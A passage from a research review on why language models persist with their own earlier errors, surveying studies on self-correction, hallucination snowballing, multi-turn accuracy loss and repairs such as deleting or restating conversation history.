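Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 per cent as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. This bound is slightly too high, because a model that attempted a problem again would sometimes get it right by luck. Asking the same question in a new conversation without the error would show how often that happens.

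### Pretraining on mistakes and their corrections

The third explanation assumes that models can already correct their mistakes and that post-training fails to bring this ability out. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested where the ability comes from by training small models from scratch on artificial school maths problems. A program wrote every problem and solution, so the researchers knew exactly which steps were wrong.

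This explanation starts from the conjecture that people who notice a mistake while writing an article delete it, so the internet text used to train models contains few errors followed immediately by a correction.

The typical mistake in these problems was to start calculating a quantity before working out the values it depends on. Ye and colleagues first examined models trained only on correct solutions. With very little extra training, they could tell from a model's internal state whether a quantity was ready to calculate, with about 99 per cent accuracy over all quantities. When the model had just named a quantity that was not ready, they could detect the mistake about 60 per cent of the time. But the model's training had included no examples of retracting a mistake.

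The researchers then made the model redo a step whenever this signal indicated an error. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 78 to 80 per cent. Detecting an error did not help much when the model could only try again at random.

The researchers then put mistakes into the pretraining data. At each step of a solution, with a set probability, the program inserted a quantity that could not yet be calculated, followed by a special token meaning "go back" and then the correct step. When that probability was one half, accuracy on the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations, rose from 78 to 94 per cent. The models had trained on problems with at most 15 operations. All the models compared saw the same amount of text, so those that saw mistakes saw fewer problems.

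Models trained on mistakes still made few of them. When the probability of a mistake in the training data was one in five, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation.

Ye and colleagues' last experiment conflicts with Tsui's result. They took models trained only on correct solutions and tried to teach them correction afterwards, using LoRA and the same kind of data. This worked much less well than pretraining on that data, and the smallest LoRA versions did worse than models with no correction training. Retraining the whole network worked, but it took about as much data as pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that correction is a separate skill that developers should teach in pretraining. However, Tsui also used LoRA, on only 5,306 examples, and closed most of the gap.

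The two results are compatible if the models began with different abilities. Llama had learned from a huge amount of human writing, which contains occasional corrections, such as edits to forum posts, marked homework, and speakers interrupting themselves in transcripts. Ye and colleagues' models had seen none. LoRA may have been enough to bring out a skill Llama already had, but not to teach a new one. The effect of "Wait" also supports this explanation, since the word can only make a difference if the model has already learned what tends to follow it. The experiments also measured different things, with Tsui testing whether a model recovers from an inserted error and Ye and colleagues testing whether it solves more problems overall.

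These results split the third explanation into two parts. Post-training may determine whether a model corrects itself in its replies, while pretraining determines how well it can do so.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

Training also affects whether a model states a doubtful answer in the first place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 30 per cent sure can expect 0.3 points if it guesses and none if it says "I don't know", so it should always guess. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting ignorance.

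Their remedy is to state a confidence level *t* in the question and subtract *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95 per cent sure can then expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, and one that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so only the first should answer.

This helps explain why models commit to an answer too early, but it is less useful for explaining why they keep it. Kalai and colleagues consider the choice between answering and abstaining. A test that marks the final answer gives full credit to a model that first says 3, notices the mistake and ends with the correct answer, 2. Such scoring encourages corrections that end in a better answer, as Tsui also argues about reinforcement learning. But it discourages withdrawing an answer without a replacement, because "I was wrong, and I don't know"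 scores no better than the error.

Rewarding right answers also doesn't guarantee that a model learns to revise. In the SCoRe experiments, models rewarded for each right answer mostly learned to give a better first answer and then repeat it.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a theory of why the gap exists. They use a matrix to represent how a small disturbance in the network's state affects later states. The matrix's spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, measures whether disturbances grow or shrink. They claim that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1, so that an error grows as the model generates more text.

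Petrova and Vejsiu present this as support for the training account, though it could have been a rival explanation, in which the blind spot comes from the way networks of this kind pass information forward. They state that training on error-free examples pushes ρ to 1 or above, that reinforcement learning brings it below 1, and that this formalises Tsui's finding.

The mathematics does not support that conclusion. According to one of the theorems, a word such as "Wait" works if its effect exceeds (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ), but the proof arrives at the opposite inequality. Models are supposed to have the blind spot when ρ is 1 or more, yet the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold rules nothing out in this case. They then use ρ = 0.95 to show that "Wait" passes it, but by their own theory a model with that value has no blind spot.

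The theory also misdescribes the comparison it is meant to explain. It treats the user's error as a fixed token in the input and the model's error as a disturbance inside the network, but in Tsui's benchmark the experimenter inserted both errors as fixed tokens.

The experimental figures are doubtful too. Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent without intervention and 6.9 per cent with "Wait", but these are Tsui's averages for 14 other models. The measured blind spots of their own four text models are 64.2, 61.5, 9.8 and 7.4 per cent, which average about 36 per cent. The paper therefore adds no independent evidence for or against the training explanation.

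### What base models would show

If post-training on polished replies created the blind spot, it should be missing or much smaller in a base model. Tsui did not test this. The "base models" in the benchmark's tables are ordinary chat models, which Tsui compares with reasoning models.

If a base model corrected both speakers' mistakes equally well but its chat version corrected only the user's, that would strongly support this explanation. It would mean that the developers' choice of training examples had removed an ability the model already had.

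If the base model had the same gap as the chat version, post-training could not be the origin. Ye and colleagues' conjecture suggests why this might happen. People fix their own mistakes before they publish, but they correct other people's in public, in replies, reviews and arguments. A model trained on such text would learn that other speakers' errors get corrected and that a writer's own errors usually don't. The explanation would then hold only in a broader form, that retractions are rare in all the text a model learns from, and it would be hard to distinguish from the view that models treat earlier text as evidence about what comes next.

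Armstrong's experiment offers slight evidence for this. In all three base models, an inserted Yes or No usually shifted the next answer toward the same response. But the questions asked for opinions, so there was no error to correct.

The test would be tricky to run because a base model has no assistant header with a learned meaning. The experimenter would have to write the conversation as a transcript with named speakers, and the names could change the result. For example, a base model may continue a mistake by a "Student" differently from one by a "Teacher". It may also correct so few errors from either speaker that the ratio means little, as with Llama-3.1-8B on the harder maths problems, and then the result would not favour any explanation.

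## Whether larger models and reasoning models still do it

Developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger and by training them to reason before they answer. Whether either change should make models less likely to persist with their earlier mistakes depends on why they do it.

If a model favours an answer because it gave that answer earlier, there is no obvious reason why a larger model would do so less. Reasoning might not help either, because a model could use it to find arguments for what it has already said. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, seeing its first answer influenced o1-preview, an early reasoning model, more than it influenced GPT-4o.

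If models treat earlier text as evidence, larger models should persist with their mistakes at least as much as small ones, relative to their usual error rate, because they are better at picking up patterns in the context. But they also know more, which makes them less likely to persist. Reasoning could help by giving the model new evidence to weigh against its earlier answer.

If models persist with their mistakes because their training data contained few retractions, size should matter little, since models trained on the same replies would learn the same habit. Reasoning training should help, at least in the reasoning before the final answer, because that is where the training examples contain corrections.

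### False claims that follow false claims

Chakrabarti measured snowballing in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote long factual answers on 401 topics with their reasoning mode switched off. A Claude model then split each answer into claims, searched the web for evidence on each one, and marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Nobody checked a sample of these labels by hand.

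For the 8-billion model, the results amount to this for every 100 claims of each kind:

| Previous claim | Next claim supported | Next claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 77 | 23 |
| Unsupported | 35 | 65 |

The relative risk is the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim, divided by the rate after a supported claim. Here it is 65 ÷ 23, or about 2.8 (2.85 using the unrounded rates).

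To reduce the effect of topics the model knew nothing about, Chakrabarti repeated the calculation using only mixed answers, which contained at least one supported and one unsupported claim. The table shows the percentage of next claims that were unsupported.

| Model size | All answers: after supported | All answers: after unsupported | Relative risk | Mixed answers: after supported | Mixed answers: after unsupported | Relative risk |
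|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74 | 95 | 1.28 | 74 | 80 | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 44 | 84 | 1.93 | 48 | 68 | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 33 | 75 | 2.25 | 39 | 60 | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 23 | 65 | 2.85 | 29 | 50 | 1.71 |

The largest model made far fewer false claims than the smallest, but its relative risk was more than twice as high. The error rate after a supported claim fell by about two thirds, from 74 to 23 per cent, while the rate after an unsupported claim fell by only about a third, from 95 to 65 per cent. Larger models are therefore much less likely to start a run of false claims, but only somewhat less likely to continue one.

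Relative risk exaggerates the change, however. The smallest model was wrong 74 per cent of the time even after a supported claim, so its relative risk could not have been higher than 100 ÷ 74, or 1.35. The odds ratio has no such ceiling. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the odds of an unsupported claim were 65 to 35 after an unsupported claim and 23 to 77 after a supported one, a ratio of about 6. The ratio is between 6 and 7 for the other three sizes. In mixed answers, it rises from 1.4 to 2.3 between the two smallest models and then hardly changes, reaching 2.4 for the largest. The data are therefore good evidence that snowballing does not go away as models grow, but weaker evidence that it gets worse.

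The relative risk also rose less regularly with model size at a temperature of zero. On a subset of 32 questions, it was highest for the 4-billion-parameter model, at 2.14, and was 1.66 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Using only mixed answers does not fully control for difficulty. An answer about a chemist may contain easy claims about her discoveries followed by hard ones about her childhood, so errors can cluster even if none causes another. Chakrabarti tested for a causal link by making tokens less likely during generation where a model's probabilities differed unusually far from those of a larger model in the same family. Applying this adjustment only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the false claims that would have followed. The second error is therefore often avoidable, but it is less clear that the first error caused it, because the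 larger model determined which tokens to suppress and its better knowledge may account for some of the gain.

### Wrong totals in a long task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied a task that requires no outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's value to a running total.

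The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with totals, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They judged only the latest step, so a model could continue from a wrong total without losing marks. For example, if the true total is 40 but the history gives 47, and the next word is worth 5, 52 counts as correct.

Models without reasoning, even large ones, became less accurate at turn 100 as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier totals were right, but their accuracy fell when the history contained errors. The length of the conversation therefore does not explain the drop.

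Sinha and colleagues suggest that models keep making mistakes because their training rewards them for producing the most likely continuation of a text, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. Their experiment comes closer than any other to testing whether a model treats its earlier errors as a sign of an unreliable speaker, because the user named a new word at each turn and the model could not get the next step wrong simply by repeating an old answer.

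Alternatively, a long list of totals that don't match the words may make the model less sure what the task is, in which case it would be making an inference about the rule and not about the speaker. The experiment also does not test whether models favour their own answers, since all the wrong totals were in the model's turns and the researchers did not compare them with wrong totals from the user.

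With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier totals were all right or all wrong. But ordinary models asked to reason step by step still became less accurate as errors accumulated.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught the reasoning models to aim for the right result instead of the likely continuation. The other possible reason is that the software removes the models' reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves them less old text to follow. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found no references to earlier totals. The models may therefore have avoided the errors by ignoring their old answers, which would be little help in a task where a model has to build on its own work.

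The researchers also looked for a similar effect in more realistic settings, using annotated records of failed runs by agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools. They estimated that about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) resembled this effect. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough, because the researchers identified the cases by reading descriptions of what went wrong, and an agent may repeat a failed action because it cannot come up with a better one.

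### Wrong thoughts planted in the working

In the running-total task, the errors were in earlier replies. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put them in the working itself. They mainly tested five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on maths, science and programming questions. The planted thoughts were of four kinds:

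- **Uninformative:** general remarks about solving the problem step by step, with nothing about the problem itself.
- **Irrelevant:** working for a completely different question, such as one about photosynthesis in the middle of a problem about polynomials.
- **Misdirecting:** working for a slightly altered version of the question.
- **Incorrect:** a flawed solution to the right question, written by a 1.5-billion version of the same model.

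The researchers left the reasoning unfinished so that the model could still recover, but it rarely did. All four kinds of thought lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92 per cent of its original score.

When Yang and colleagues showed the models a question and a thought and asked whether the thought was helpful, most recognised that irrelevant thoughts were not, and the largest models were almost always right. The models' failures with irrelevant thoughts therefore did not come from an inability to judge them, a result that resembles hallucination snowballing. However, the models were much worse at recognising an incorrect solution than at solving the same problem from scratch, as Tyen and colleagues had found with earlier models.

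Larger models did worse when the planted thought was irrelevant and cut to a tenth of its full length, with the smallest model scoring 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern, but with full-length irrelevant thoughts, accuracy was about the same at every size. This fits the idea that larger models are better at continuing whatever text they receive, for example by following a few lines about photosynthesis with more about photosynthesis.

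The researchers also read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on short irrelevant thoughts. In 28 of them, the model continued in the manner of the planted text. In 29, it paused at least once to re-examine its reasoning but checked only the details of the wrong problem. A model can write "Wait" many times without questioning the assumption that matters, so there is reason for caution in counting such words as evidence of self-correction.

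Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a planted incorrect or full-length misdirecting thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but the models still scored at most about half of what they did without a planted thought. An extra instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

These results look worse than Tsui's, in which reasoning models had only a small self-correction blind spot, but the two studies used different measures. A model that corrects few errors, whether its own or the user's, can have no blind spot by Tsui's measure. Yang and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the planted text. They tested only open-weight models, because outsiders cannot insert text into the reasoning of commercial models.

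### Settling on an answer early

Reasoning is also of limited use if the model has effectively chosen its answer before it starts reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested this with one question about whether a user who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Jo ran Qwen3-8B 210 times, with five different system messages and with reasoning on and off. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6 runs, so 95 per cent of its recommendations were wrong. Nine of the ten correct ones came with reasoning on, but Jo estimates that reasoning corrected only about 5 per cent of answers. In one run, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the car was already parked near the car wash, but did not settle where the car was.

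An earlier version of the test suggested that reasoning helped much more. Jo limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which cut off 31 replies before they reached an answer, and the scoring did not count these as wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

Jo also used a second model, trained to describe another model's internal states in words, to look for the answer before it appeared in the text. The second model gave "walk" just before the recommendation in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. It also gave "walk" at that point in five of the six runs that ended with "drive". The method was fragile. On a test where the answer was already visible, rewording the question put to the second model raised its success rate from 2 in 16 to 11 in 16.

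The study tested one small model on one question, and it doesn't show that the model was persisting with a mistake. Qwen3-8B may instead have overlooked the need to take the car, and more reasoning will not help a model that keeps overlooking the same fact.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs that agents settle early. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer each of 100 research questions ten times, using search tools, and compared the model's internal states after the fourth step across the ten runs. On questions where the states were more alike, the runs tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35).

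Much of this link between similar internal states and similar behavior came from the evidence the agents found. Runs that retrieved similar text had similar states and behaved similarly, and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the overlap in text. It was also absent on the harder questions. Similar states did not indicate a right answer either, since they were about as similar on the 21 questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it usually got right.

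Mehta and Datta therefore interpret the measure as showing "settling, not failure". In their view, a commitment is premature only if the agent settles before it has gathered or used evidence that would have changed its course, and they did not observe this directly in their experiments. When they told the agent to commit to a strategy, its runs were 28 per cent less variable than with unrelated filler of the same length, but no more accurate.

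### Tests on models released in 2026

The most direct evidence about recent models comes from a new set of sharded conversations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used 627 requests from Laban and Hayashi's test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. (This is a separate study from the one on how models represent their own messages.)

In about a third of cases, a model did clearly worse when the request arrived in pieces than when it arrived in one message. For right-or-wrong tasks, this meant that the model succeeded with the complete request and failed when it was split up. Each of the five models had at least five such cases on all six tasks, so the problem persists in models released in 2026. The loss varied by model and task, and a high score on complete requests did not predict a small loss. The researchers limited replies to 1,000 tokens,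 which may have held back any model that reasons at length.

The researchers then tested how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier replies. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Average scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100. On a smaller set of conversations, scores rose by 6.9 points, and by 6.8 when the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversation.

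An average can hide opposite effects, because an earlier reply may contain useful work as well as mistakes. To look for such effects, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations with clear losses, replaced one earlier reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score, although most replacements changed nothing. The 63.7 per cent is somewhat inflated, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and a lucky rewrite after any of them would count as an improvement.

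*ToolTurns* (2026) tested models that use tools over several related requests. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7 per cent of opening requests and 68.6 per cent of second follow-ups. GPT-5.4-mini dropped only 2.1 points, but from a much lower 57.6 per cent. These drops may not measure persistence at all, because the model that graded the answers did not see the tool results from earlier requests and could not always tell where a reused fact had come from. The paper also cautions that the pattern does not isolate the harm from depending on earlier conversation.

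There appears to be no published sharded-conversation or error-persistence test for the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. It is unknown whether they still persist with their mistakes, or how often.

### Correcting in the working but not across turns

A reasoning model that can correct its mistakes while it works may still stick to a wrong answer in the next turn. In Jay's snowball problem, a model given all the details might write "3 hours" in its working, then account for the snowballs melting and change the answer to 5 before the user sees anything. Training that scores only the final answer encourages this because it doesn't penalize discarded guesses.

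The situation is different if the model has already told the user 3 hours in a finished message. In many systems, the working behind that answer is gone, along with any doubts or alternatives the model considered. The user then adds the detail about melting but doesn't ask the model to check anything. To get to 5 hours, the model has to reread the user's messages and work out the answer again.

The running-total experiment suggests that reasoning models can do this when the task is clear and the user's messages contain everything they need. In a sharded conversation, the earlier reply often contains a partly suitable program or a set of guesses that the model can extend, which may be why reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also lost accuracy in Laban and Hayashi's test. If the model begins its new reasoning by restating the old answer, that answer may act like the thoughts that Yang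 and colleagues planted, and the model is then likely to continue from it.

This would explain why reasoning protected one model from wrong answers in earlier turns, while another model did not recover from wrong working even with reasoning. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the explanation remains a conjecture until someone tests the same model with the same error in both places.

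## Which repairs work, and what they show about the cause

The three explanations agree about what some repairs should do and disagree about others:

| Repair | The model favours its own answers | The model treats earlier text as evidence | The model rarely learned to retract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the model's earlier replies | Helps, because no old answer remains to favour | Helps, because the misleading text is gone | Helps, because there is nothing to retract |
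| Restate the user's information | Helps little while the old answer remains | Helps partly, because the right information gains weight | Helps if the model treats the restatement as a new request |
| Say that someone else wrote the error | Helps a lot | Helps only if the new author seems less reliable | Helps if the new author is the user, whose errors models do correct |
| Train the model | Helps if training removes the preference | Helps if training gives the user's words more weight | A few thousand examples of corrections should be enough |

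All three explanations predict that deleting the mistake will work, so the success of that repair doesn't show which one is right. Changing the stated author of the mistake would distinguish them best, but this repair has the least evidence.

### Deleting earlier replies

Developers can leave earlier messages out of a request. Huang and colleagues tested this on real chat logs with four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. They gave each model five versions of the history:

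- **Full:** every earlier message.
- **Summarised:** the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary in place of each reply.
- **Last turn only:** the previous user message and the reply to it.
- **User only:** the user's messages, with "[Response provided]" in place of each reply.
- **Nothing:** only the current message.

GPT-5 then compared each new reply with the one the model gave when it had the full history. Summaries did best and often beat the full history, while the last turn alone often matched the full history. With only the user's messages, replies were somewhat worse in quality but stayed on topic about as well. With no history, they were much worse. Summaries also cut the median length of replies by about a quarter, because models with the full history tended to repeat their earlier answers.

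These results show that earlier replies are often unnecessary, but they don't show that those replies do harm. Huang and colleagues counted 36.4 per cent of the later messages as ones a model could answer without any history. In addition, GPT-5 judged only which reply was better, not whether either was correct.

Huang and colleagues hid the model's earlier replies on sharded maths problems, which have correct answers but are revealed over several turns. Accuracy recovered only part of the way to its level on complete problems. In one conversation that improved, the model had concluded that the problem was impossible because of faulty reasoning from an early turn.

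The gain was only 2.7 points in Li and colleagues' test, but *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports a larger one on the 107 database requests from Laban and Hayashi's test. GPT-5.4-mini got 56.1 per cent right with the full history and 69.2 per cent without its earlier replies.

### When the user needs the earlier reply

In one of Huang and colleagues' conversations, a user asked for citations and then wrote, "The second one is not working." A model that can't see its earlier citations can't identify which one the user means.

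Deleting the assistant's messages does the most damage when a model uses tools, because the results of its actions may appear only on the assistant's side of the conversation. *Agentic Context Management* tested this on simulated calls to a telecoms helpdesk. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 scored between 68 and 79 per cent with the full history. Without the assistant's messages, all three scored zero because they repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

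Deleting the model's earlier answers also makes the conversation less consistent. Someone who has approved a draft wants the next version to build on it. A user who got a wrong answer may want to be told that the answer has changed, but a model that cannot see its old answer can give a different one without saying so. This fixes the error but leaves the user with two conflicting answers.

Huang and colleagues tried to limit these drawbacks with a classifier that decides at each turn whether to keep the earlier replies. It uses features such as the type of request and the length of the conversation to predict whether GPT-5 would rate the reply written with the full history higher, then subtracts a penalty for long histories. The classifier reduced token use but did not improve the answers. For GPT-5.2, it kept over 99 per cent of the performance of always using the full history, with 87 per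 cent of the tokens. It worked about as well for the other three models, so whether a model needs its old replies seems to depend more on the conversation than on the model.

### What deletion removes

Deleting a reply removes its content, its authorship and its length together. If a developer deletes "Jay needs 3 hours" from the snowball conversation, the conversation loses the wrong number, an answer marked as the model's own, and any working that came between the user's facts. If the model then correctly answers 5 hours, any of these changes could be the reason.

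Length seems to matter least, since the gain in Li and colleagues' test did not depend on it.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* studied the effect of content using 111 passages that assistants had written in 30 sharded conversations. For each passage, it compared many regenerated final replies with and without the passage, keeping everything else identical. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average, but 16 of the passages changed it by 25 points or more, compared with about 9 expected by chance. A minority of passages therefore caused most of the harm or benefit.

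They checked the method with passages whose effect they could predict. Removing an empty passage made no significant difference, and removing a planted falsehood raised accuracy by 36.8 points. Removing a passage that contained the whole request and the correct database query lowered accuracy by 44.7 points. Old replies therefore help or harm mainly through what they contain, as the second explanation predicts. But a model that favoured its own answers would also be misled more by a planted falsehood than by an empty passage. To measure the effect of authorship, they would have had to attribute the same falsehood to someone else.

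### Restating the user's information

Restating leaves the old replies in place and gives the model the user's information again. Laban and Hayashi tested two versions on four tasks. In Recap, the user ends a sharded conversation with an extra message that repeats every piece of the request. In Snowball, every user message repeats all the pieces so far and adds a new one. These are the average scores:

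| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Sharded | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Snowball | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Recap, which repeats all the user's earlier messages in a final turn, recovered about half of the performance GPT-4o lost when instructions were spread over several turns. Snowball, which repeats the earlier messages at every turn, recovered 18 per cent. "LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports that Snowball recovers 15 to 20 per cent of the loss, but the paper's own figures give 31 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

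The most useful comparison for identifying the cause is between Recap and a single message with all the pieces. Both give the model the whole request in the latest message. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when that message stood alone and 76.6 when it followed the sharded conversation, even though Recap gave the model extra attempts. Missing or scattered information cannot explain this 14-point gap, so something in the earlier conversation still lowered the score. The model's own replies are the most likely cause, but Recap also kept the user's earlier messages and made the context longer.

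A product could not use Recap as tested, because it would have to know which of the user's messages was the last. Snowball avoids this problem but sends more text, turning Jay's five pieces into 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15.

ERGO, a method that Khalid and colleagues published in 2025, restates the request only when the model seems to be going wrong. It tracks entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy jumps, a model rewrites the user's messages as one prompt, and the conversation continues without the earlier replies. ERGO's success could therefore come from either restating the request or deleting the replies.

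*Agentic Context Management* reran ERGO on requests that GPT-5-mini usually failed with the full history. ERGO raised accuracy from 60.0 to 80.0 per cent on maths and from 15.8 to 43.9 per cent on Python functions, while deleting the model's replies gave 85.0 and 73.7 per cent. One possible reason ERGO did worse is that entropy does not rise when a model is confidently wrong, as the models in Simhi and colleagues' tests often were.

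### Rebuilding the request without the model's replies

The same paper proposes its own repair, AC3, which runs before each reply:

1. A separate call to a model reads only the user's messages and writes out the full request.
2. A second call compares the assistant's work with that request and lists what is right and what is wrong.
3. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the rewritten request, the work judged correct and the user's latest message.

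This is the main version. Others add the analysis to the conversation or have a model rewrite the whole history. The table compares it with the other repairs on the requests that GPT-5-mini usually failed, in per cent correct:

| History | Maths | Python | Database | Software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| ERGO | 80.0 | 43.9 | 12.0 | 43.5–52.2 |
| Earlier replies deleted | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |
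| AC3, with at most three resets | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |

Each figure comes from 25 requests or fewer. Testing on requests that a model has already failed also inflates the gains, since it would get some right on a second try anyway. But on all 107 database requests, AC3 raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 56.1 to 75.7 per cent. The maths gain is doubtful because in a related run the analysis contained the answer 47 per cent of the time, and AC3 brought no gain on the remaining problems.

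AC3 mostly works by deleting and restating, even though it is designed to keep correct work. In one test, it kept only 5 of 66 passages, and those it removed were no more harmful than those it kept. The researchers attribute the gain to rebuilding the request from the user's messages.

In a variation on the first step, the model writing out the request could also see the assistant's replies, and accuracy fell from 80 to 40 per cent on maths, from 53 to 11 on Python and from 32 to 8 on database queries. (These figures are for the version that adds its analysis to the conversation.) Telling the model to rely only on what the user had said didn't bring accuracy back up to the earlier level. This model had given no answer of its own to defend, but the old replies still misled it, which fits the second explanation better than the first. But the tests were single runs on about 20 requests each,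 and GPT-5-mini wrote both the replies and the reviews, so familiar wording may have contributed.

The finding also points to a risk in some of Laban and Hayashi's advice to users. When a conversation goes wrong, they suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and taking the result to a new conversation. A model that still has its mistakes in context may copy them into the summary. Users can avoid this by collecting their own messages instead.

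Summaries can carry errors forward in the same way. When the researchers had a model condense the history faithfully, GPT-5.4-mini scored 53.3 per cent on the database requests, slightly below its score with the full history. The summaries did not flag an error in any of the 340 cases. Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries did better, perhaps because one sentence leaves little room for a mistaken assumption, or because GPT-5 judged the responses by preference rather than correctness.

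AC3 needs two or three extra model calls for each turn it analyses. In the helpdesk test, it scored 7 to 12 points lower than using the full history, although with so few calls the difference may be due to chance. In real chats, GPT-5-mini preferred AC3's replies to those written with the full history. But in another check, three other judges preferred the replies written with the assistant's messages deleted.

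### Finding the turn that went wrong

If one misreading caused the failure, deleting everything unnecessarily discards the rest of the conversation. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called Loci that estimates which turn caused the failure. In its example, a user wants a flight "Not before 6 p.m." The model records this as a flight before 6 p.m., so every flight it proposes is wrong. When the user rejects one, the rejection does not show which recorded requirement is wrong.

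Loci considers each flight the user might want and works out which requirements would have to be wrong if that were the right one. Suppose the model has recorded three requirements (before 6 p.m., direct and under $300), and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right. The user has rejected the only flight that meets all three. With invented flights, the calculation is:

| Remaining flight | Requirements it breaks | Weight |
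|---|---|---|
| A | Time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| B | Time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| C | Time and direct | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| D | Price | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |

The weights add up to 0.252. Flights that break the time requirement account for 0.171 of that, so the probability that the time is wrong is 68 per cent. The probability is 32 per cent for the price and 4 per cent for the direct flight. Loci deletes the requirement most likely to be wrong if its probability is above an upper threshold. If the probability is between the upper and lower thresholds, Loci asks the user to confirm the requirement, and if it is below the lower one, Loci keeps all the requirements.

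Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on games of Twenty Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B playing both the questioner and the user. After a first wrong guess, the model needed on average another 8.1 exchanges to find the answer with Loci, 20.2 when it checked its most recent interpretations first, and 41.8 when it restarted the game. Restarting is therefore slow when the conversation contains information that took many questions to collect. When the task was to fill in details such as a hotel's price and area, which a model can ask for again, the model needed 2.6 exchanges with Loci and 3.2 when it restarted.

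Llama was much worse than Loci at finding its own mistakes, and recovery took 41 per cent fewer exchanges on average with Loci. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever caused the original misreading may also distort the model's diagnosis of it. They did not test whether Llama was better at finding another model's mistakes, so the result is not evidence that it was biased towards its own answers.

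Loci needs a list of everything the user might want and assumes that the user's goal stays the same. If the user changes their mind, the method will look for a misreading that never happened. Each check also requires another message from the user.

### Changing who wrote the error

There appears to be no published test of relabelling, a repair in which a developer keeps a mistake in the conversation but attributes it to someone else. The closest new evidence is in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, where Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B complete maths problems and planted a wrong answer in the conversation history. The model's accuracy fell from 90.2 to 33.0 per cent when the assistant's turn contained a wrong solution, and to 63.1 per cent when the user hinted at the same wrong answer.

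This looks like a strong effect of authorship, but the two versions also differed in format, and Lin and colleagues warn that they are not a matched test. A prior solution may simply influence a model more than a hint does.

In the earlier results, changing the label removed Gemma's bias but made almost no difference to Qwen. Tsui's edits inside the network did not change the label.

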